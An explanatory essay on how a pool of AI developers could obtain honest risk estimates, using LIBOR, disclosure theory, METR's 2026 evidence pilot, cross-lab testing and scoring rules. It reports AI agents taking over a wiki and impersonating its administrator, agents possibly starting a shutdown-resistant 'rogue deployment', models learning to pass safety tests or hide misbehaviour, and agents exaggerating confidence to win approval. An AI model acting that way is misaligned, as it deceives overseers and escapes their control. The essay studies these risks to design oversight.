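LIBOR finally ended because banks had largely stopped making one another the unsecured loans it was supposed to measure. In a speech in July 2017, Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, described one combination of currency and loan length for which about a dozen banks submitted figures every day. In all of 2016, those banks together had made only 15 transactions of the relevant kind, so on most days their figures were estimates with no transactions from that day to base them on.

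In their 2018 article *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, Brian Coulter, Joel Shapiro and Peter Zimmerman tried to keep the self-reported estimates but make them more reliable. Banks know a good deal about one another's borrowing costs, and the mechanism uses that knowledge to discourage false submissions. Rivals may spot a false figure that an administrator would accept. But in any scheme of this type, the rivals have trading positions of their own, and some Barclays traders had friends at the banks that would have been checking them.

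Regulators chose to replace LIBOR. For dollar contracts, the main successor is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. Banks don't submit estimates for SOFR, because it is the median rate, weighted by loan size, on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt, a market worth more than $1 trillion a day. The last LIBOR rates ended in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), although EURIBOR continues in reformed form.

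Regulators avoided misreporting by switching to SOFR, which is easier to measure honestly but doesn't measure what LIBOR was meant to measure. Lenders who hold government debt as security hardly care whether the borrower is sound, so the rate contains almost no information about how risky banks are.

### How far the comparison with AI risk goes

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would share some worrying features with LIBOR, including a small group of members with a financial stake in the result, a question that calls for judgement, and an administrator that belongs to the industry. The Authority would have three founders, whereas the dollar panel had 16 banks, and no federal body would oversee it. A developer could also have far more money at stake in one release. Traders at Barclays asked for false figures to make perhaps $2m, while developer A in the earlier example stood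 to gain $9bn.

An AI developer also has more room for judgement than the LIBOR banks had. In a calm market, the banks disagreed by only a few basis points, so an outlier attracted attention. Two developers could sincerely differ by a factor of ten about the risk of the same model, so hardly any estimate between their figures would look suspicious. A developer that chose the convenient end of that range could say, as Hayes did, that it had only selected from reasonable answers.

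AI developers' risk estimates would be harder to check than banks' LIBOR submissions. Economists tested the submissions against credit default swaps, and regulators could fall back on actual loans. There is no comparable market price for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A contract that paid out after a global disaster would be worth little to the buyer if neither the seller nor the courts survived, so its price would reveal little about the probability of disaster. The statistical tests that exposed the banks would also have very little data, because model releases are rare. If five developers each assessed 20 models a year, they would produce 100 reports, a number the dollar LIBOR panel reached in seven working days for a single loan length.

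Developers have one reason to be honest that the banks lacked. When Barclays moved LIBOR, its trading counterparties bore the loss, whereas a developer that understates a catastrophic risk is itself exposed to the catastrophe. As developer A's case showed, though, that exposure can be too small to outweigh the profit from a release.

No measure of the probability of catastrophe can therefore be free of opinion, as SOFR is. Such a measure is more feasible for narrower questions, such as whether a model's safeguards withstood a fixed set of attacks. It would leave out much of what the pool's members want to know, as SOFR leaves out the soundness of banks, but a developer could not improve its result merely by reporting a lower number.

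## Asking for checkable evidence instead of a probability

A developer that shares test results instead of a probability can still choose which tests to run, how to run them and which results to share. Collecting evidence therefore shifts the pool's risk from lying toward selective testing and reporting.

### Probabilities or the material behind them

A bottom-line judgement is quick to collect and gives away few secrets. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A rival could learn little from that phrase alone. Anthropic published it with the report's reasoning, an internal review and an independent review by the nonprofit evaluator METR, so readers could challenge the judgement.

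Sharing only probabilities loses information even when everybody is honest. Suppose two developers both start with a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Each then finds a warning sign that is five times as likely in a flawed model as in a sound one. Each now puts the chance at 9%, so the average of their reports is also 9%. That is right if both developers ran the same test and found the same sign. But if the two signs are independent, the chance given both is 34%. Both developers report 9% in either case, so whoever pools the reports needs the test records to tell which case applies.

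### Why a developer with good results will show them

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think that a pool would not have to demand the evidence. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. Each can prove its score but can't fake one, and each wants to look as safe as possible. The pool knows the five scores but not which developer has which, so it gives every silent developer the average of the scores not yet disclosed.

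| Scores still undisclosed | Score the pool assumes for a silent developer | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 75, 50, 25, 0 | 50 | the developer with 100 |
| 75, 50, 25, 0 | 37.5 | the developer with 75 |
| 50, 25, 0 | 25 | the developer with 50 |
| 25, 0 | 12.5 | the developer with 25 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

At each step, the silent developer with the best score gains by disclosing it, which lowers the average score of those still silent. In the end, the pool treats silence as a score of zero and knows every developer's score. Economists call this *unravelling*. The same reasoning applies to partial disclosure. If a developer proves only that its score is "at least 40", the pool should assume it is exactly 40, because a developer with a score of 60 would have proved that instead.

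This is much better than cheap talk can achieve, because the developers' bias does no harm, however large it is. But it requires that the pool know the evidence exists, that disclosure impose no burden, and that the pool assume the worst when a developer discloses nothing. None of these conditions holds reliably among AI developers.

### Where unravelling stops

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that bad results can stay hidden when outsiders aren't sure that there is anything to disclose. Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, but only three-quarters of developers have run the test, and a developer that hasn't run it can't prove that. Developers with scores above 33 disclose them, and those with lower scores stay silent, so the pool can't distinguish them from developers with no result. Half of the silent developers are hiding scores that average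 17, and the other half have no score but would average 50 if they ran the test. The pool's best guess for any silent developer is therefore 33, so a developer with a score of 5 does better by staying silent. If 99% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would fall to 9.

Incidents are harder still, because outsiders often don't know that one has happened. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board for solving tasks together, and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before it became public in September 2026. For most of that time, hardly anyone outside the company knew enough to hold its silence against it.

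Disclosure also has a downside for the developer. If showing a result is as bad for a developer as losing 20 points of its score, only developers with scores above 40 will show theirs, and the pool should treat silence as a score of 20. In AI the downside can be large because the evidence is useful to competitors. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that a rival with privileged access to a model learns what it can do, how its safeguards work and where they fail. The rival can also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation.

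According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged these leaks as a drawback of disclosure, along with a worse one: developers may avoid looking for risks they would then have to report. METR proposes disclosing in tiers, with some material going only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. This reduces the harm from disclosure but doesn't give developers a reason to look for risks.

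People are also less suspicious than they should be when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran laboratory games in which a sender could show a receiver a true quality score or hide it. Senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts, and receivers overestimated quality when the score was hidden. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and that senders withheld scores accordingly.

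In the example with five developers, suppose the pool stops after the first step and takes silence to mean 37.5. The developers with 25 and 0 then stay silent, and the pool overestimates their average by 25 points. Many receivers in the experiments remained too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. An AI pool would rarely get such feedback, because hidden results seldom come to light. Receivers did better when the experimenters showed them how often senders with each score had disclosed. A VoxEU article about the experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

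The argument also requires the pool to know what the silent developer wants, and it may not. If a hold would stop only developer A, the pool can assume that any results A withholds about its own model are alarming, and that any results rival C withholds about A's model are probably reassuring. But if a hold would bind the whole industry, A might or might not want one, so the pool can't tell which kind of result A is withholding.

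### How to mislead without a false word

A developer can also disclose something true but leave out its context. It can report only the lowest of several risk estimates, as in the earlier example, or run many different tests and report only one that the model passed.

Suppose a safe model passes any test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, and the pool thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely. If a developer runs one test and reports a pass, the pool should put the chance that the model is safe at 82%.

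Now suppose the developer runs ten independent tests and reports a single pass without mentioning the other nine. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one of the ten, but a dangerous one will also do so 89% of the time. The pass is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and the chance that the model is safe is only 53%. The pool still estimates 82% because it doesn't know about the other tests. If it had seen all ten results, it could easily have told which kind of model it was, since a safe model passes about nine and a dangerous one about two.

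The way a developer counts attempts can change a result just as much. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers reported about their tests of dangerous abilities, though DeepSeek reported no tests. For hacking challenges, Anthropic reported whether the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI reported whether it succeeded at least once in 12. OpenAI often counted one attempt when testing whether a model could improve itself.

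A model that solves a task on 5% of its attempts would score 5% if allowed one attempt, 46% if allowed 12 and 79% if allowed 30, and all three figures would be true. A higher score here means more danger, so a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to allow few attempts, and one that wants to alarm people about a rival's model has a reason to allow many.

### What to require from members

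The simplest protection is to announce in advance that the pool will count any missing result as the worst possible one. The pool then no longer relies on its members' scepticism, and a developer that hasn't run a test has a reason to run it. This rule would be unfair to a developer that can't run the test, so an outside assessor should be able to grant exemptions.

For that rule to work, the pool has to name the tests before anyone runs them. It should record which tests each member will run, on which version of the model, with how many attempts, and what counts as a pass. This largely deals with Dye's problem, because everyone then knows which results to expect. Naming the tests in advance works less well if a developer can try them in private first and then argue for a list that suits its model.

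Full logs make selective reporting harder. A member should hand over every run from an agreed period, including abandoned ones, along with the instructions and tools it gave the model. The tools matter because they help show how hard the developer tried to bring out a dangerous ability, which it may miss if it makes little effort. Logs don't prove that the record is complete, because a developer can delete a run or carry it out elsewhere.

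Access to the model lets others check a result without trusting the logs. Suppose A reports that its safeguards fail against 2% of attacks, when the true figure is 10%. An outsider who tries 100 attacks of the same kind would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing two or fewer failures. Access is less useful for detecting rare failures. If the safeguards fail once in 100,000 attacks, a test of 100 attacks will almost certainly find no failures.

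Members also need common protocols, or their results won't be comparable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions two standards that its staff contributed to. STREAM lists what a company should disclose to show that its tests were rigorous, and at the time it focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers independence, access and openness in outside evaluations.

One weakness of a shared test is that developers can prepare for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's position on Arena, a popular ranking site, may partly reflect adaptation to the site instead of general ability. A pool can reduce this problem by agreeing on the method in public and keeping the questions secret until the test. The report also cites a review that found 42% of the questions in one widely used mathematics test to be invalid, so someone should check the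 pool's questions too.

### METR's pool of evidence from four companies

The closest thing to a working pool of evidence by late 2026 was a pilot that METR began that February with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot led in May to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the companies.

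Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). Each also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could reveal, and METR wrote one public report about the industry.

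In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this reassurance to weaken within months.

This arrangement made disclosure easier for the four rival companies, because METR could combine their evidence without any of them having to share it with the others. It also drew out material that a company would have been unlikely to publish unprompted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

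METR could run its own tests on a model, but it could not check everything the companies supplied. It also relied on their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It is hard to confirm how a company trained a model, even with access to the finished model.

No company could veto the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

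The companies could also influence the result by redacting or anonymising any non-public information about themselves, and METR was unusually frank about this. It promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a flag. This is still better than an unexplained omission, because METR had seen the missing material and vouched that it did not alter the conclusions, but readers had to trust METR's judgement of what was relevant.

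Any company could also leave unannounced until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left. Dye's problem therefore arises again, this time with whole companies. In the earlier example, five developers had honest risk estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%. If the two most worried developers left silently, the average would fall from 3% to 2%, and readers would see what looked like a complete report from three willing participants.

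METR's need for good relations with the companies affected what it wrote. One commenter on METR's summary of the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. That is a reasonable editorial standard, but METR lists it among the effects of those relationships, and readers can't tell how many borderline claims METR would have kept if the company had been less important to it.

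METR depends on companies to let it in, not to fund it. It accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credit, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR on wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the science they rely on.

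Some of these concessions have benefits. Avoiding comparisons between companies protects a pool from the pressure that drove banks to lower their LIBOR figures, since no company stands out as the riskiest. The option to leave silently may have persuaded cautious lawyers to let their companies join. A pool that decides on releases could not make either concession, because it has to know whose model is dangerous and who has refused to show its results. It could keep the private reports and the intermediary, and name all members before the first test so that everyone would notice if one left.

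METR itself wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. It has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026. (METR also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports that year, in some cases with redactions, but there it was checking a case that the company had written.)

### Developers testing each other's models

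In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct approach by running their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

A developer in this arrangement can't choose which results about its own model to publish, because its rival holds them. The rival is tempted to make the model look worse, but the published findings show little sign of this. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, and somewhat worse than its own reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and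 o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but Anthropic had concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The favorable findings deserve more weight than the critical ones because they go against the reporting company's interest.

Even these results need careful interpretation. OpenAI's staff wrote the conflicting requests by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. Models tend to do better on attacks designed for other models, and OpenAI said it had expected Claude's good result partly for this reason. In one jailbreak test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for mistakes by the grading software. Neither company claimed an exact comparison, and OpenAI suggested that more standardisation would make future rounds easier.

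The exercise also didn't cover the hardest case, which is testing a rival's unreleased model. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so no finding could delay a release, and anyone with an account could try to repeat the tests. A company testing an unreleased model would have more to gain from exaggerating its findings and more to learn from the test.

The two companies nearly agreed on a second round in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The proposed agreement, as summarised in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, would have been legally binding, required each company to promise not to keep the other's data, and again covered only models already on the market.

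Ehsan recounts that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". He suspects that lawyers disliked the paper trail. If a rival warns a developer in writing and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. A developer can avoid receiving such a warning by refusing the test. His explanation of this deal is a guess, but the incentive to refuse is real, and it is a reason to make such tests compulsory for every member.

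Competition law is a less certain obstacle. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data.

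### Agreeing on the results and disagreeing about the risk

Even if a pool gets all the evidence it asks for, its members may accept every result and still reach different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants companies to share their evidence instead of asking the public to trust their private judgement, but she warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on tests of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on such tests.

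A company with no serious incidents this year may have a safer model, or one that has become better at hiding what it does. METR advises assessors to examine both a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems.

Honest members can agree on the test results and still arrive at very different estimates of risk. For example, two developers might agree that a model's safeguards stopped 90 of 100 attacks, so each expects a serious attack to succeed 10% of the time. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will mount such an attack, and a 50% chance that a success would lead to catastrophe, so it estimates the risk at 0.5%. The second puts those chances at 50% and 80%, so its estimate is 4%. With a risk threshold of 2%, the first would release the model and the second would hold it.

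The shared evidence has still narrowed the argument by showing the pool why the estimates of 0.5% and 4% differ. The developers agree about the safeguards but disagree about the attackers and the harm. The pool should therefore ask for each of those probabilities separately, with reasons, so that other members can challenge them. The first developer may sincerely believe that serious attacks are unlikely, or it may have chosen 10% because it wants the release, and testing the model cannot show which is true.

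## Paying for accuracy with scoring rules

A developer usually loses nothing by reporting a convenient probability instead of the one it believes. A *proper scoring rule* changes this by having the pool charge each member a penalty once the outcome is known, based on the probability it stated. The penalty is designed so that a member expects to pay the least when it states the probability it believes.

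The Brier rule sets the penalty at the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p and reports r. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting p. If she believes 70% and reports it, she expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% would raise that to 0.25.

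The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she gave it 70%, the penalty is 0.36. If she gave it 1%, the penalty is 4.6, and if she called it impossible, the penalty is infinite. Reporting r instead of p adds p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) to her expected penalty, an amount that is again zero only when r = p.

The pool turns a score into money by multiplying it by a fixed sum, called the stake here. The proof that honest reporting is optimal holds for any stake, however small, provided the forecaster cares only about her score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, points out that this condition often fails when somebody will use the forecast to make a decision.

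### What a false report would cost developer A

In the earlier example with three developers, A believes that its model carries a 3% risk, and by reporting 2% it can turn a hold into a release worth $6bn to it. Under the Brier rule, the false report raises A's expected penalty by (0.03 − 0.02)², or 0.0001 of the stake. The stake would have to reach $60 trillion for that increase to match the $6bn gain, which is about 62 times what investors thought Anthropic was worth in May 2026. Under the logarithmic rule, the increase is about 0.0022 of the stake, so a stake of $2.7 trillion would be enough.

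The problem is this severe because the probabilities are small. In each row of the table, a developer understates a probability by a third to gain $6bn.

| Honest estimate | Report | Brier stake needed | Logarithmic stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | $150bn | $74bn |
| 30% | 20% | $600bn | $213bn |
| 3% | 2% | $60 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 0.3% | 0.2% | $6,000 trillion | $28 trillion |

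The expected Brier penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the probability a developer reports and the one it believes. A developer that believes the risk is 3% can't understate it by more than three points. If both probabilities fall by a factor of ten, the gap does too, and the stake has to rise a hundredfold to keep the expected penalty the same. The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to the ratio between the two probabilities, so at low probabilities its stake has to rise only about tenfold.

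The deterrent also depends entirely on the penalty A would owe after a catastrophe. With a Brier stake of $60 trillion and a 97% chance of no catastrophe, A would most likely owe $54bn after an honest report and $24bn after the false one, so the scoring rule itself would leave A $30bn better off for having understated the risk. In the other 3% of cases, the false report would add $1.17 trillion to a penalty that A could never pay anyway.

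*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that must report their confidence before a human lets them act alone. Under the Brier rule, an agent exaggerates when approval is worth more to it than the stake times the squared distance between its honest report and the approval threshold. An agent therefore loses least by lying when its honest report is close to the threshold. Deterring A from reporting 2% when it believed 2.1% would take a Brier stake of $6,900 trillion. The same group tested the theory's five predictions on language models, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, and confirmed all five.

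### Correcting for what the developer wants

If the pool knew exactly what A stood to gain, it would not need to pay trillions. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a forecaster whether it will rain so she can decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can make his advice honest by compensating him for what he loses when she picks the park.

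The pool could do this by paying A $7bn whenever it held A's model. At a risk of 2%, release is also worth $7bn to A, because it brings a gain of $9bn less a 2% chance of losing $100bn. A would then prefer release at any risk below 2% and a hold at any risk above it, just as the pool does. Adding a small scoring stake would give A a reason to report the exact figure.

The pool would have to pay $7bn for every hold, which would encourage developers to build dangerous models to collect the payment. It would also have to know A's gain accurately. If release is worth $10bn to A before counting catastrophe, and not $9bn, the same $7bn payment makes A want release at any risk up to 3%. Boutilier shows that the possible misreporting grows with the uncertainty about the expert's interest, and that a scoring rule which punishes errors more steeply near the decision threshold can limit the misreporting.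 For A, a steeper rule means a larger stake, which brings back the original difficulty.

Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, shows that no payment scheme can overcome this uncertainty while the pool asks only for a probability. Suppose a developer would gain either $9bn or $10bn from release, the pool can't tell which, and a developer of either kind could hold any belief about the risk. A payment scheme can then make honesty the best choice for both kinds only if the pool ignores their estimates when it decides. This is true however close the two gains are.

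Cowgill's solution is to ask the developer what it would gain from a release as well as for its risk estimate, and to set payments that make it report both honestly. This can be expensive because the payments sometimes have to leave the developer with extra money. It is also awkward for a safety body, because among developers with the same risk estimate, those with more to gain must be at least as likely to be allowed to release.

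*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) instead lets the developer understate its risk. The pool calculates the lowest risk that a developer at the 2% threshold would be willing to report, and approves a release only if the reported risk is no higher than that. Suppose A's report alone decides, and the pool uses a logarithmic scoring rule with a stake of $100bn. A developer with a true risk of 2% would report as little as 0.023% to get a release worth $7bn. If the pool requires a report of 0.023% or less, developers with risks above 2% would expect to lose more money by reporting that low than the release is worth, while developers with risks below 2% would still find it worthwhile.

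The decision is right, but the reports lose most of their meaning because every developer with a true risk between 0.023% and 2% reports 0.023%. A pool could not average these figures or pass them on to anyone else. After a catastrophe, a developer that had reported 0.023% would owe $839bn. Under the Brier rule, no bar works unless the stake is at least $17.5 trillion, since a developer that reports zero when the risk is 2% loses only 0.0004 of the stake. Like compensation, this fix requires the pool to know how much release is worth to the developer.

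### When the pool holds the model

The mayor will find out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, and Cowgill likewise assumes the outcome becomes known whatever the decision maker does. But a pool that holds back a model never learns whether releasing it would have led to a catastrophe, so it can't score the forecast that led to that decision.

It could cancel the score for whichever option it did not choose. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of why this fails. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and it pays experts for improving the current forecast of the option it picks. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company picks wind and she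 earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she instead claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

Scoring forecasts against whatever happens after the decision has a similar defect, because it gives an adviser a reason to recommend holding every model. An adviser with no interest in AI companies might receive $100,000 minus a Brier penalty on that stake. If the pool releases a model with a 3% risk, she expects to lose $2,910 even with an honest forecast, because nobody can predict whether the harm will occur. If the pool holds the model, the outcome is easy to predict and she loses nothing.

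Chen and colleagues, building on work by Othman and Sandholm, show that a market gives such forecasters a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability it had assigned to the action it took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who marks one randomly chosen question from each exam and gives more weight to the questions she was less likely to pick.

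For a pool, this means releasing some models it believes are too dangerous. Suppose it releases one in every 1,000 models that it would otherwise hold. With the gains and losses in the earlier example, this would cost society an average of $12.5m per held model with a 3% risk, which might be worth paying for honest forecasts. But the lottery would also have to include a model with a 50% risk, giving it a one in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe just so that forecasts can be scored. Making the lottery rarer increases the payments. At one in 1,000, a $1m score becomes $1bn. Chen and colleagues also assume that the experts don't care which action the decision maker takes. A does care, so it would still have its $6bn reason to lie.

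*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the lottery by having two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision maker can then always take the action it prefers. In equilibrium every forecaster expects a score of zero, so the pool would need some other way to pay forecasters for their work.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer also let the decision maker follow the advice every time, but they give up on learning the full forecast. They prove that if a payment encourages good recommendations, the only other information it can elicit is the expected value of the recommended action, not the probability of any particular outcome. The payments that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project.

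In the three-developer example, release brings society $25bn in total, including $16.5bn for customers, and a catastrophe costs it $1,250bn. An outside adviser with a ten-thousandth share would earn $2.5m from a safe release and lose $125m in a catastrophe. She would prefer release at risks below 2% and a hold above that, which is also the pool's threshold. Few people could pay $125m, though, and an adviser who shares only the gains would recommend releasing everything. A developer would need a much larger share to offset its own interest. To prefer a hold at a risk of 3%, A would have to take on 48% of society's gains and losses, and would owe $600bn after a catastrophe.

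Over the years, a pool might at least learn whose advice was better. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision maker and a rival adviser who each want the public to think they are the better informed. The public sees only the results of the options actually chosen. If the two choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed one in the long run. But a decision maker trying to pass the test may choose badly. With two options, no such test can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and tossing a coin can guarantee that much.

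Babichenko also considers a decision maker who can accept or reject each of a series of risky projects, a choice much like release or hold. When the adviser and the decision maker move in turn, a test can identify which is better informed if the adviser goes first, but not if the decision maker does. A pool that wants to compare its members' judgement should therefore record their recommendations before it announces a decision, which takes no extra effort.

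### When nobody is left to pay

After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to pay or collect the penalty that a scoring rule imposes, as with a contract that pays out after a global disaster. A developer that expects this will discount the penalty.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, explain that any proper scoring rule stops being proper when the forecaster gives one outcome more weight than another. If a developer believes the probability of catastrophe is p and gives the catastrophe penalty a weight of w, its best report under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule is wp/(wp + 1 − p). Suppose A believes the risk is 3% and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone would collect the penalty after a catastrophe, so w is 1/2. Its best report is then about 1.5%, which is below the pool's threshold, even if it has no stake in the release. If A is sure that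 nobody would collect, its best report is zero.

Raising the stake doesn't help, because w multiplies a large penalty just as it does a small one. Taking a deposit in advance makes the penalty easier to collect, but it works only if A cares about getting the money back, which A won't if it expects to be destroyed along with everyone else.

### Paying people with no interest in the release

The most direct fix is to score forecasters who don't work for a developer and own no shares in one. Since they gain nothing from a release, a modest payment tied to their score gives them a reason to be honest.

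A scoring rule gives experts very little protection against outside pressure. An expert with a Brier stake of $1m loses $100 on average by reporting 2% when she believes 3%. Anyone who offers her more than that to misreport, in money or in future consulting work, can make it worth her while. The stake also pays poorly for effort. If she starts at 2%, and a month of research would tell her whether the true figure is 1% or 3%, the research raises her expected payout by only $100. The pool would have to pay for her time separately and rely on her professional standards for the quality of the work.

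A forecaster who dislikes taking risks may still misreport under the Brier rule, which is proper only for people who want to maximize their average payment. She can narrow the gap between her best and worst payments by moving her report towards 50%, so she would tend to overstate a small risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) aims to remove this limitation.

Disinterested experts also know less than the developer's staff, who have trained the model and seen it fail. The pool can give these experts access to test records, but the quality of the records then limits the quality of their forecasts.

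### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

A pool can avoid several of these problems by asking about an outcome that is more likely than a catastrophe and will be settled by a fixed date, whatever the pool decides about release. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such substitute outcomes among the known fixes. An independent test result is a good candidate because it can arrive before the release decision.

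Suppose an outside laboratory has 30 days to get a full set of prohibited instructions out of A's unreleased model. Before the attempt starts, A has to state the probability that the laboratory will succeed. A's staff have attacked the model themselves and believe the probability is 40%. If A says 20%, the pool will skip two extra weeks of testing, which saves A $0.2bn.

| | A reports 40% | A reports 20% |
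|---|---|---|
| Penalty if the laboratory fails (60% likely) | $0.8bn | $0.2bn |
| Penalty if the laboratory succeeds (40% likely) | $1.8bn | $3.2bn |
| Expected penalty | $1.2bn | $1.4bn |

*Brier penalties with a stake of $5bn.*

With a Brier stake of $5bn, the false report saves A $0.2bn in testing and costs it $0.2bn in expected penalties, so any larger stake deters it. With the logarithmic rule, a stake of $1.9bn is enough. The Brier stake is 12,000 times smaller than the $60 trillion needed for the catastrophe forecast. A factor of 400 comes from the wider gap between the honest and false reports, and a factor of 30 from the smaller amount of money that depends on the forecast. If the same forecast decided whether a release worth $6bn went ahead, the Brier stake would have to be $150bn.

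The pool should therefore base the release decision on the test result, not on A's forecast of it. The forecast then matters less, but it is still useful. The laboratory can take a forecast of 40% as a warning that there is probably something to find. If A forecasts 5% and the laboratory breaks the model on the first day, the pool has some reason to doubt A's other claims.

Even an honest developer would expect to pay $1.2bn here, so nobody would join unless the pool returned a similar fixed sum to each member. That sum must not depend on the member's own forecast.

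A record of such forecasts also becomes informative within a reasonable time. Lovén, Do and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration generally grows with the inverse square of its size. By a standard approximation, the pool would need about 54 tests to tell whether an event happens 40% or 20% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. To distinguish a 3% risk of catastrophe from a 2% risk with the same error rates, it would need about 2,600 releases, of which about 78 would end in catastrophe if the risk were 3%.

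The pool could also ask for forecasts of how many serious incidents after release an outside monitor will confirm within six months. It can score these forecasts only for models it has released, so the question is better suited to reviewing models already on sale than to deciding whether to release a new one.

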